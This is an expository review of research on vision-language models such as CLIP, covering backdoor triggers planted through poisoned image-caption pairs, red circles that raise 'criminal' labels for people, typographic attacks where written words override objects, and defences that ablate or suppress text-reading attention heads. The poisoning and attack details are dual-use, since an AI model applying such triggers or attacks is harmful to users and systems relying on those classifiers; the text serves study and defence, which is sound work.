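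Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found that 300 planted pairs among 3 million were enough for a patch covering less than 1% of the image to produce the target label about half the time. The number of pairs mattered more than their share of the data. 300 pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million, while the effect of 75 pairs weakened once the dataset passed a million. Larger models also learned the link between patch and label more reliably, which matches the trend for red circles.

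The same kind of experiment shows that a conspicuous patch doesn't produce a particular label by itself. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), a CLIP model trained without planted pairs gave the target label to 0.00% of the images with the patch, while a model trained with them gave it to 99.94%.

Captions of web images are usually true, unlike those of most planted images. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested a closer equivalent in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, adding the patch only to images whose captions already contained the target word. With 0.07% of the data marked this way, the patch produced the target label 95% of the time in a ResNet-50, an older type of image network, but only 19% of the time in a ViT-B/16. The model can already use the object in the picture to help identify such a caption, so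 learning the patch may help it less in training.

Huang and colleagues also found what looks like an unplanned trigger. Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times in a public dataset of about 3 million image-caption pairs. The researchers searched their own model for a pattern that would push other images towards that caption, and found one that worked 92% of the time. A pattern recovered from a publicly released OpenCLIP model worked 99% of the time. Such a search can sometimes find an effective pattern for a label that has no trigger, so running the same test on ordinary captions would have strengthened the case.

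Planted triggers resemble a circle that acts as evidence more than one that acts as a pointer. Carlini and Terzis found that pairs of unrelated images had an average similarity of 0.78 with the trigger patch and about 0.1 without it. The patch therefore overwhelms the rest of the picture, whereas a pointer has to preserve the content it points to. The experiments make it plausible that a few hundred news or police images could tie a circle to "missing person", but they don't show that so few could train CLIP to focus on what is inside the circle. At the rate found in the search, YFCC15M would contain about 175 marked images, and the CLIP models trained only on it hardly follow the circle.

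### The missing experiment

The direct test is to retrain a model without the annotated images in its training set and see whether it still responds to a circle. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. A control model would be trained with the same number of ordinary images removed instead. If the response depends on a learned convention, it should shrink only in the model trained without annotated images. If the models respond because the circle is conspicuous, both should respond about equally.

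Researchers have run similar experiments on other cues. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of image-text pairs that looked most unusual from datasets with planted triggers and retrained the models. Most of the triggers then worked less than 1% of the time. Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B with different amounts of text in the images, and found that the models easily learned to read that text when the captions repeated it.

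Drawn marks are harder to test because the response is strong only in large models trained on a lot of data. OpenAI's dataset is not public, so the natural choice would be a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. Marked images would also have to be removed thoroughly from the training data, since a few hundred missed images might be enough to preserve a link.

Adding marks would take less work than removing them. Carlini and Terzis needed about 600 GPU-hours to train one model on 15 million pairs. Researchers could train one model on a dataset of that size with several thousand added photographs, each with a green circle around the detail its caption describes, and a second model on the same data without the circles. If only the first model learned to follow circles, and followed green ones better than red ones, that would directly support the convention account.

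## How a red circle changes the labels given to people

CLIP's response to drawn marks matters most when the picture shows a person and the labels are judgemental. CLIP had trouble with such labels even on unmarked photographs. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 10,000 photographs of faces, with a list that included crime-related and non-human labels. How often CLIP chose one of these labels depended on the person's race, gender and age. It chose one for 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9, compared with 13.9% of people in their thirties.

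Agarwal and colleagues then added the label "child" to the list, without changing the model or the photographs. The figure for the young children fell to 4.3%, while the figure for people in their thirties stayed almost the same, at 13.4%. Most of the children who had been given a crime-related or non-human label had received it because no other label on the list suited them.

### The experiment with and without a circle

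In 2023 Shtedritski and colleagues adapted this method to measure the effect of a red circle. They used 1,000 computer-generated faces from the FaceSynthetics dataset and 1,352 people cropped from COCO photographs, each taking up at least a tenth of the original picture. The labels came in three groups: honest ("honest man", "honest woman" and "honest person"), neutral ("man", "woman" and "person") and criminal ("criminal", "thief" and "suspicious person"). CLIP classified every image twice, once unaltered and once with a red circle.

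The tables give the share of images in each group, without the circle and then with it. (One neutral share appears in the paper as "505.%", which must be a slip for 50.5%, since the three shares add up to 100%.)

| People from COCO | Honest | Neutral | Criminal | Change in criminal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 22.7% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.5% | 29.8% → 47.9% | +18.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 25.0% → 2.7% | 46.5% → 43.1% | 28.6% → 54.2% | +25.6 |
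| ViT-B/16 | 19.4% → 4.7% | 56.7% → 39.3% | 23.9% → 56.0% | +32.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 15.3% → 4.9% | 61.8% → 48.2% | 22.9% → 46.9% | +24.0 |
| RN50x16 | 26.5% → 13.6% | 30.5% → 39.5% | 43.0% → 46.9% | +3.9 |

| Synthetic faces | Honest | Neutral | Criminal | Change in criminal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 0.5% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 19.1% | 63.9% → 80.9% | +17.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 1.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 32.5% | 57.9% → 67.5% | +9.6 |
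| ViT-B/16 | 0.7% → 0.0% | 49.1% → 37.1% | 50.2% → 62.9% | +12.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 85.2% → 70.5% | 14.8% → 29.5% | +14.7 |
| RN50x16 | 0.7% → 0.1% | 46.4% → 52.2% | 52.9% → 47.7% | -5.2 |

The share of people given a criminal label rose in all four vision transformers on both sets of images. With ViT-B/16, about 430 more of the 1,352 people from COCO got a criminal label when a red circle was drawn on the picture, an increase too large to be due to sampling chance.

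RN50x16 is the exception. It is a convolutional network, an older design that scans the image with small filters, and OpenAI trained it on the same 400 million pairs as the transformers. Its criminal share rose slightly on COCO and fell slightly on the synthetic faces, by about 50 images in each case. The paper gives no margins of error, so these changes may mean very little. If the training data links circles with crime, this network either didn't learn the link or doesn't show it with these labels.

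On COCO, the honest labels almost disappeared. With the 336-pixel ViT-L/14, they fell by 21.1 points, while the neutral share rose by 3.0. The circle may have made "criminal" fit better or "honest man" fit worse, but we can't tell which from the shares, because the choice of label depends only on the differences between scores. The synthetic faces had hardly any honest labels to begin with, so the extra criminal labels had to replace "man", "woman" and "person". This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to the word "honest".

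### A better pointer is not a stronger accuser

The criminal labels might be a side effect of pointing, if the circle directs CLIP to the person and CLIP then labels that person more harshly. In that case, the models that follow a circle best should show the largest shift. Shtedritski and colleagues report both measures for each model but don't compare them. The middle column below shows how often each model found the person described by a sentence in RefCOCO+, using the circle together with the blurred and grey copies.

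| Model | Finds the described person | Change in criminal share, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 60.0% | +18.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 58.6% | +25.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.7% | +32.1 |
| RN50x16 | 57.6% | +3.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 49.5% | +24.0 |

ViT-B/16 and RN50x16 are equally good at finding people, but the circle shifts ViT-B/16's labels by 32.1 points and RN50x16's by only 3.9. RN50x16 is also better at finding bird parts, with 30.6% against 22.2%. Among the transformers, the model that is best at locating things has the smallest shift. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results show no sign that models that locate things better give more criminal labels. The person also fills most of each cropped picture already, so the circle has little to single out. It seems more likely that the circle increases the picture's similarity to certain words wherever it is drawn.

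This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only large models can learn from rare marked images. ViT-B/32 is a small model that hardly responds to a circle around a bird's beak, yet its criminal share doubled on both sets of images. A model may learn to link a circle with a few words more easily than it learns to focus on what is inside the circle. The experiments with planted triggers support this explanation, since a few hundred pairs were enough to tie a patch to a label. Alternatively, the shift may have nothing to do with marked images in the training data.

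### What the forced choice hides

Without a circle, the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 put 63.9% of the synthetic faces in the criminal group, compared with the 33% expected from picking labels at random. ViT-B/32 put 14.8% of the same faces there, using the same nine labels. Switching between these two encoders therefore changes the result by 49 points, much more than drawing a circle does.

The absolute size of these figures means very little, because CLIP has to choose one of nine labels, and the list doesn't include "computer-generated face" or "none of these". If "suspicious person" matches the look of a rendered head slightly better than "person" does, hundreds of faces will end up in the criminal group. The 2021 audit had the same problem with images of children.

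The increase is harder to dismiss, because the faces and the labels were the same before and after the circle was added. But it also depends on which labels were offered. Shtedritski and colleagues didn't include one such as "a photograph with a circle drawn on it", which would have been true of every marked image. That label might have taken many of the images that went to "suspicious person", much as "child" did for the young faces. If it had, the sensible interpretation would be that CLIP detects the circle and, when no label describes it, favours the words that most often accompany circled people.

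The increases are also difficult to compare across models. On the synthetic faces, ViT-B/32's criminal share doubled from 14.8% to 29.5%, while the 336-pixel ViT-L/14's rose by only about a quarter, from 63.9% to 80.9%. Yet the odds of a criminal label rose by the same factor, 2.4, in both models. None of these figures measures how far the underlying similarities moved, since a tiny change can switch the label when two labels have close scores.

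### Red, a circle, or any mark at all

The experiment tested only red circles. The paper's supplement compares squares, arrows, crosses and several colours, but only for finding things, not for labelling people. We therefore can't tell which property of the red circle produces the criminal labels.

If the colour changes the labels, a red square should work about as well as a red circle, and a blue circle should do little. If CLIP has learned that circled people tend to be suspects, a blue circle around the face should still change the labels, but a red squiggle in the corner should not. If any drawing on a portrait makes it look less like an ordinary picture of a person, a green tick might be enough. The line may also hide part of the face, which would matter more for the synthetic heads than for a whole person on a beach. Testing these control marks on the same images would take little effort,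 and it is odd that the paper omits them after comparing so many marks on birds.

Ide and colleagues provide a little evidence about colour from a test of CLIP on coloured words. Hue moved the embeddings along a good-bad direction and, to a lesser extent, a safe-dangerous one. If CLIP associated red by itself with something bad, red should have scored lowest on the good-bad scale, but blue did. This result doesn't support the simplest version of the colour explanation, though a test on single words can't show how a red line affects the labels given to a face.

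Shtedritski and colleagues' own explanation, that CLIP learned the link from news pictures, missing-person reports and police footage, is still an untested hypothesis.

Biases of this general kind do come from web data. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that CLIP had learned many social biases from unfiltered image-text pairs. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a public web dataset and found that men, and people who appeared Black or Middle Eastern, were disproportionately linked with crime-related content. Simple counts of what occurs together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. CLIP could have learned to link circles with crime in the same way, if the two occur together often enough. Testing that hypothesis would require a count of circled people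 and their captions, which Girrbach and colleagues did not make.

Shtedritski and colleagues report one figure for everybody, with no breakdown by race, gender or age. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a circle increases crime-related labels equally for everyone or mostly for groups that the web already connects with crime.

### Do generative models make similar associations?

The criminal-label experiment used OpenAI's original CLIP models. People who want a judgement about a picture today are more likely to ask a generative model, and the closest evidence for those models is about coloured words. In a test by Ide and colleagues, four generative models labelled 100 short sentences positive, neutral or negative, scored as +1, 0 and -1. The table gives the largest shifts in average score compared with black text.

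| Model | Largest upward shift | Largest downward shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | -0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | -0.36 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | -0.06 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | -0.01 |

A shift of +0.42 could mean that 42 of the 100 sentences moved up one step, from negative to neutral or from neutral to positive. That is a large effect for a change that leaves every word the same, but it is the most extreme of 36 combinations of word type, hue and intensity, so a typical colour would have a smaller effect.

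The effect of colour differed between models. Colour barely changed the answers of the two LLaVA models, although they take their image network from CLIP, where hue does shift the embedding. An association in the embedding evidently doesn't have to affect the model's answer. Ide and colleagues treat the CLIP test as a diagnostic aid and don't claim that it explains what the generative models do. The effect also depended on the format of the text. In longer texts with the praise in one half and the criticism in the other, colour had no effect on Qwen2-VL-7B, which followed whichever half came last. In IDEFICS2-8B, these texts widened the gap between the most favourable and the least favourable colour from 0.52 to 0.78.

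None of this involves a person or a drawn shape. *SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) is a little closer. It finds that simple visual and textual cues can change whether a generative model judges an action safe, even though the scene stays the same.

Image generators allow a test in the opposite direction, from the idea of a criminal to a picture. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Google to make computer-generated faces look like those of people with or without a criminal record. The models complied with more than 97% of the requests. Even when one of the prompts forbade text, placards and the style of a police mugshot, a classifier could tell the criminal versions from the others 77% of the time for Google's model and 86% for OpenAI's, compared with 50% for guessing. So these models seem to give people with a criminal record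 a recognisable look even when the prompt rules out such marks. The experiment doesn't test whether a mark on an innocent person's photograph would make a model describe that person as a criminal.

Generative models can decline to answer. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight of them 1,505 unmarked photographs of faces and asked, among other things, whether the person looked more like "a criminal or a law-abiding civilian". The correct answer was "Cannot tell", which was one of the options. On the nine legal questions, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 86.4% of the time and Llama-3.2-Vision 7.0%, with an average of 60.0% across the eight models. A newer version can do worse than an older one, as Qwen2.5-VL scored 82.8% and Qwen3-VL 45.7%. Because "law-abiding civilian" also counts as a mistake, the error rates don't measure how often the models called people criminals. They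 do show that several current models will judge a stranger's character from a face even when they are given the option not to.

*FairLens* has no marked images, so the obvious next experiment would be to add a red circle to those same photographs. This would show whether a mark turns "cannot tell" into "criminal", and would avoid the main weakness of the 2023 test. *StylisticBias* (2026) varied what a face looks like while keeping the identity fixed, over about 28 million judgements by six models, and found that a small number of visual cues caused most of the bias. But the effect was strongest for judgements such as "stylish" or "poor", and judgements of personality were comparatively stable. That is some reason to doubt that a circle would affect these models as strongly as it affected CLIP.

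### Policing, moderation and recruitment

Pictures used in police work often already have marks on them. For example, an officer may circle one person in a security camera still to show colleagues where to look. If a program built on CLIP then labels that person "suspicious", the label may only reflect the officer's suspicion, but in the report it looks like an independent second opinion.

Officers also circle witnesses and victims. In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 people who have done nothing wrong, 500 are circled as witnesses. At its COCO rates, ViT-B/16 would give a criminal label to about 280 of the circled people and 120 of the others. Witnesses would make up 70% of the people flagged, although they are half of the archive.

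Using the unmarked originals would remove that difference but still leave about 240 innocent people with a criminal label. The classifier is already bad without the circle, which makes it worse, so even a good policy on marks wouldn't fix it. Shtedritski and colleagues say that nobody should use their marking method to analyse sensitive data.

The risk also depends on the task. If a circle affects every candidate image in the same way, that effect cancels out when a system compares images to find a person, but not when it compares labels for one image. A system that uses circles safely to find people can therefore become unsafe when someone adds a step that describes the people it finds.

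In content moderation, the risk from a red circle depends mostly on the filter's list of labels. A filter that only sorts pictures into "spam" and "not spam" can't label anyone a thief, but one that looks for pictures of crime might flag a holiday snapshot in which somebody has circled a friend. Someone could also abuse such a filter by drawing a circle on another person's photograph and reposting it. How often either happens in practice is unknown, because the published tests use research images and moderation systems usually combine a picture with its text and the account's history.

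Applicants' photographs rarely have circles on them, so the results on coloured text are more relevant to recruitment. A scanned CV or reference may contain highlighted phrases or a recruiter's red underlining. An applicant could also set the flattering words in green. With Qwen2-VL-7B, this might help in a two-line summary but not in a full-page letter, judging by the difference between the results on short and long texts. With another model the reverse could be true, so an employer can't assume that one model's result holds for another.

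Asking a model to judge an applicant from a photograph is a mistake whether or not the photograph has marks on it. *CSR-Bench* (2026), a safety test for multimodal models, includes requests to judge from appearance alone how suitable people are for a job or how much risk they pose, and counts only a refusal as correct.

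## How written words and logos override the picture

A written word differs from a circle or an arrow because a caption can repeat it letter for letter. If a photograph of a wine bottle and its caption both include the word "Riesling", a network that recognises the letters can pick out that caption even among captions for other wine bottles. Lin and colleagues found that contrastive models easily learn to read such text.

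Training also brings the embeddings of images showing a written word close to those of images showing the object it names. Pictures of a yellow cab and of a sign reading "TAXI" can both have "taxi" in their captions, which pulls their embeddings together, and the loss has no term that keeps them apart. The word and the object agree on a real cab, and pictures where they conflict are probably too rare for a model to learn which to rely on. The word may even be the easier cue, because cabs vary in colour, shape and viewing angle much more than four printed letters do.

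### Error rates with handwritten and typed words

In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label on an object, and CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau published a test set of 180 photographs, with 20 kinds of object and 8 different words on sticky notes. Two other sets used the same design: PAINT, with 110 photographs, and RTA-100, with 1,000 photographs, 100 objects and 100 words.

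Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected a more varied set of images in *SCAM*. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase on it. The researchers then made two more versions of each photograph, one with the word painted over in the colour of the note and one with the word typed back in using a standard font. All three versions include the note, so any drop in accuracy comes from the writing rather than the note itself.

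Each model had to choose between two labels, the object's name and the written word. In the paper's example, a clock with a note reading "taxi" scored 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock". At a logit scale of 100, a difference of about 0.02 in cosine similarity produces those percentages.

| Share of objects named correctly | Word covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
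| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-L/16, 384 pixels | 99.7% | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The first four rows are contrastive models and the rest are generative. The two OpenAI CLIP models in the table score well below 50%, so they follow the written word more often than the object. Across all 99 contrastive models in the test, accuracy fell by about 26 points with handwritten words and 36 with typed ones. The ranking is similar on RTA-100, where OpenAI's 336-pixel model scores 39.9%, the OpenCLIP model 56.4% and SigLIP 77.4%.

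These error rates come from a two-way choice in which the written word is always one of the options, so they don't apply directly to a list of labels that omits that word. The test also predates the newest models. It includes the first SigLIP but not SigLIP 2 or MetaCLIP 2, and its closed generative models date from 2024 and 2025.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwritten ones, which is roughly true for generative models. Handwriting misled the average generative model on 325 images, and typing on 297. Among contrastive models that were over 90% accurate with the word covered, typing misled the average model more often, on 495 images compared with 359 for handwriting, and hardly any image misled a model only when the word was handwritten. Results from digitally added words therefore probably overstate how often a real note would mislead a contrastive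 model.

Larger notes lowered accuracy more. Models with smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, presumably because they can resolve finer lettering. Network size showed no clear relation to the drop. Handwritten words mislead OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 about equally, so following written words doesn't seem to need a large model. The two models differ more on drawn marks, with ViT-L/14 finding bird parts from a red circle more than twice as often as ViT-B/16.

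### The training data makes a difference

The same results allow a fairly clean comparison of training sets. Six ViT-B/16 models learned from CommonPool, a pool of image-text pairs from the web, with a billion training samples each. They differ in how researchers filtered the pool.

| Filter applied to the pool | Accuracy with a handwritten word |
|---|---|
| Caption mentions an ImageNet class | 91.8% |
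| Image resembles ImageNet images | 91.0% |
| Basic clean-up | 90.1% |
| None | 88.7% |
| LAION's method | 79.2% |
| High similarity according to OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 71.2% |

All six were at least 97.5% accurate with the word covered, so the differences are not due to general ability. The last filter keeps the pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as a good match. A model that reads text in images will give a high score to an image whose text repeats its caption, so the filter probably keeps many such pairs and leads models trained on them to read text too. Westerhoff and colleagues likewise suggest that this filter spreads the vulnerability.

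The effect also depends on how much training a model has had. Seven ViT-B/32 models that had seen only 128 million samples were between 88% and 91% accurate with the word covered, and writing changed that by less than 2 points in either direction. These models can recognise everyday objects but apparently haven't learned to use the text. Excluding these seven and six even weaker models from the 99 would raise the average drop in accuracy for handwriting to about 30 points.

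### Where the word enters the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that carry a written word into the image embedding and switched them off. They studied five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They made test images by printing the name of a wrong class at a random place on each photograph from a set covering 100 ImageNet classes.

First they trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word. The word classifier did badly in the early layers, but its accuracy jumped in the second half of the network and passed 99% at the last layer in every model. The object classifier's accuracy rose gradually across the layers.

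In each layer, the attention heads copy information between vectors, and then a small network called an MLP processes each vector separately. Accuracy tended to rise after the attention heads and fall after the MLP, which makes sense because the class token can get information about a word only through the heads. But a linear classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so the heads needed a separate test.

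To find the heads involved, Hufe and colleagues printed text across the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs that originally contained little text. They gave head $i$ in layer $\ell$ the score

$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}(t)\,A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of photographs, $A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is this head's attention from the class token to patch $t$, and $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 for patches with text and 0 for the others. Each fraction is the share of the head's patch attention that falls on text. Two rows of a 14 by 14 grid make up a seventh of the picture, so a head that spread its attention evenly would have a share of about 0.14.

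In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word classifier's accuracy began to rise only after those layers. A head that always attends to the bottom of a picture would also score high, but the next step should remove most such heads because it uses images with text in random places.

### Switching off the reading heads

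Ablation means switching off a component to see what changes. In this case, the program sets the head's contribution to the class token to zero. If $C$ is the set of ablated heads, then

$$\mathcal{H}_{i,\ell,\text{cls}}\leftarrow 0 \quad\text{for every head } \mathcal{H}_{i,\ell}\in C$$

The patches still exchange information through these heads as before. Only the class token loses its input from them.

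The program builds $C$ one head at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head. It ablates the candidate together with the heads already in the set and measures accuracy on images with and without printed words. If the candidate doesn't improve accuracy on the images with words, the program skips it. The search ends when accuracy on the images without words has fallen a full percentage point below the original model's, or after ten skips in a row. The final sets range from 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B to 29 of the 288 in ViT-L.

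| Model | ImageNet-100, no added text | With a wrong word | With a wrong word, text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

The arrows show accuracy before and after the ablation. ViT-G gained the most on this test, 22.06 points, but that was only about 60% of the accuracy it had lost to the words. The other models recovered a little over 70%. Gains on RTA-100 were smaller, between 11.9 and 16.6 points. The program enforced the one-point limit only on ImageNet-100, but losses on two other ordinary datasets mostly stayed within it. The largest was 1.7 points, for ViT-L at telling types of aircraft apart.

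The last column shows a much simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the lettering and a program blurs it before CLIP processes the image. It beats the ablation for every model, by nearly 11 points for ViT-G, and barely affects ordinary accuracy. Hufe and colleagues point out that the detector has to run on every image, while the ablation adds no computation once it is in place. That is a fair argument for using the ablation in a system that handles millions of images a day, but blurring is probably the better choice for anyone who just wants the fewest errors.

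Ablation also makes a model worse at reading when the user wants it to read. When models matched pictures of words to a short list, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 63.5% to 51.3% for ViT-H. The larger models keep most of this ability, so some word information must still reach the class token by other routes. This fits the incomplete recovery on the attacked images.

### A test of cause and effect

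Accuracy could rise after ablation for reasons other than lost text, so Hufe and colleagues also varied how strongly the heads drew on the patches. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches to fill the rest:

$$A^{\alpha}_{i,\ell}=\left[\alpha,\;\frac{(1-\alpha)\,A^{*}_{i,\ell}}{\lVert A^{*}_{i,\ell}\rVert}\right]$$

Suppose the class token puts 0.6 of its attention on itself, 0.1 on one patch and 0.3 on another. At $\alpha=0.4$ the two patches get 0.15 and 0.45, and at $\alpha=0.8$ they get 0.05 and 0.15. Raising $\alpha$ therefore reduces how much of the picture passes through these heads.

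The printed words became less effective at changing the label as $\alpha$ rose and more effective as it fell. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, contradicting both this formula and the main text. The graded response is better evidence than the ablation alone because the same heads weakened or strengthened the attack depending on how much they copied from the patches.

The original model seems to make a similar adjustment by itself. Hufe and colleagues examined the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 of layer 6. It attended more to the patches when an image had a printed word on it, and otherwise mostly to the class token. Its attention to the patches was higher for a random image with a printed word than for a random image from the original set 89% of the time. Some of the originals also scored high, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags. The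 head therefore responds to small written marks on ordinary photographs as well as to deliberate attacks.

A logo with lettering might act through the same heads. The logo that lowered accuracy on Kauffmann and colleagues' truck photographs could be an example, but they didn't examine individual heads. These tests used text, so they don't show whether purely pictorial logos also act through those heads.

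### Finding reading heads without labels

*Dyslexify* needs images with correct labels because it measures accuracy after every candidate head. Its score also measures where a head attends but not what the head copies from there. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*.

They began by breaking down the output of each head into simpler features. A small network takes the output $x_i$ of head $i$ and turns it into a long list of features $f_i$, most of which end up as zero for any given image:

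$$f_i=W_i\,x_i+b_i,\qquad z=\mathrm{top}_{128}(f_1,\dots,f_h)$$

The second step keeps the 128 strongest features in the layer and sets the rest to zero. A second network then predicts the combined output of all the heads from those features alone. This is a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Because each matrix $W_i$ takes input from only one head, every feature belongs to one head, and the researchers call each head's set of features its dictionary. They trained dictionaries for the last fifth of the layers, using ImageNet photographs without their labels.

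They then scored each feature in two ways. For the clarity score, they collected the images that activate a feature most strongly and calculated the average cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings:

$$\mathrm{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(u_i,u_j)$$

Here $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the embeddings of the $N$ images for feature $c$. A feature for Siamese cats has high clarity because its images are similar. The images for a feature that responds to lettering might include a perfume bottle, a street sign and a watermarked landscape, which have little else in common, so its clarity is low. A head whose features have low clarity on average is a candidate reading head.

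The text attribution score uses images with a word printed in a strip along one side. If $a_j$ is the attention paid to patch $j$ and $g_j$ is how well the content copied from that patch matches the feature, the attribution of the patch is

$$r_j=a_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k a_k g_k\Big)$$

A patch gets a positive value if paying more attention to it would strengthen the feature. Dropping the negative values and averaging the rest over the text patches gives $R_{\text{text}}$, and doing the same for the other patches gives $R_{\text{other}}$. The score is

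$$\mathrm{nTAS}=\frac{R_{\text{text}}}{R_{\text{text}}+R_{\text{other}}}$$

An invented example with two patches shows how nTAS differs from the score in *Dyslexify*. A head splits its attention equally between a patch with text and a patch with a dog, so its share of attention on text is 0.5. If the text patch matches the feature with a strength of 1.0 and the dog patch with 0.2, the attributions are $+0.2$ and $-0.2$, and nTAS is 1. If the strengths are swapped, nTAS is 0. The attention is the same in both cases, but the feature responds to text only in the first.

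In the late layers, heads with low clarity tended to have high text attribution, although the two scores are measured quite differently. Liu and colleagues selected the heads in each layer with extreme values on one score or the other. In those heads, they moved all of the class token's attention onto the class token itself, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$ in the earlier test.

The clarity score has a limitation because it uses CLIP to measure how similar pictures are. If the same few words appear on many pictures, those pictures count as similar, and a reading head then looks like an object head. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding words from a set of five to the scoring images. For ViT-H/14, the correlation between the clarity ranking and the benefit of suppressing each head fell from 0.28 to zero. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, solved the problem.

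### Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active

A defence that is always on also removes information from pictures with no misleading text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a version that decides for each image. It measures the size $\varphi_i(x)$ of what head $i$ adds to the class token, and suppresses the head only if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that size over ordinary photographs. The best threshold was as low as 0.25 for some models. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 40% of ordinary images would exceed that, so the switch is less selective than it sounds. The choice of $\theta$ also relied on labelled images with added words. Only the always-on version with the clarity score is free of labels throughout.

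The averages below cover five OpenCLIP models. For the last column, an image editor added wrong words to photographs as neon signs, billboards, watermarks and similar lettering.

| Accuracy | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's set | PAINT | Edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
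| Clarity, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity, when active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text attribution, always on | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Text attribution, when active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 46.9% is in percentage points, from 39.4% to 86.2%, and comes from the always-on clarity version with ViT-H/14 on Materzyńska's set. The version that turns on only when activity is unusual gains at most 40.0 points. The abstract also reports a loss of up to 1% on ordinary photographs, which is true of the average but not of every model. With ViT-bigG/14, the always-on clarity version loses 3.3 points, and turning it on only when activity is unusual reduces the loss to 0.4.

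The choice of which heads to suppress matters. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew twenty random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set they had selected. On average, suppressing a random set changed accuracy on images with words by between -5.1 and +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by between 3.9 and 11.6 points. Suppressing the heads chosen for low clarity worked better than suppressing even the best random set in all five models, though by only 0.2 points in the largest.

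### How the two methods compare

The new method looks more accurate than *Dyslexify*, but its lead is uncertain on some of the tests. Hufe and colleagues reported better results for *Dyslexify*, their own method, than Liu and colleagues got when they reran it. Hufe and colleagues' figures for *Dyslexify* average 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Materzyńska's set and 72.2% on PAINT. Compared with those figures, the always-on versions of the new method lead by about 1 to 2 points on RTA-100, and the new method scores lower on PAINT.

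The large lead on Materzyńska's set also needs some caution, because the two methods seem to have been tested on different numbers of images. The new method's percentages are consistent with a test of 160 images, while those for *Dyslexify* are consistent with the full 180. On PAINT, the percentages suggest 110 images for one method and 103 for the other. These mismatches can't fully explain a lead of nearly 20 points, but the comparison isn't as closely matched as the paper claims. The advantage also depends on the model. On RTA-100, the always-on clarity version beats the rerun of *Dyslexify* by 9 points with ViT-H/14 but loses to it by 3 with ViT-L/14.

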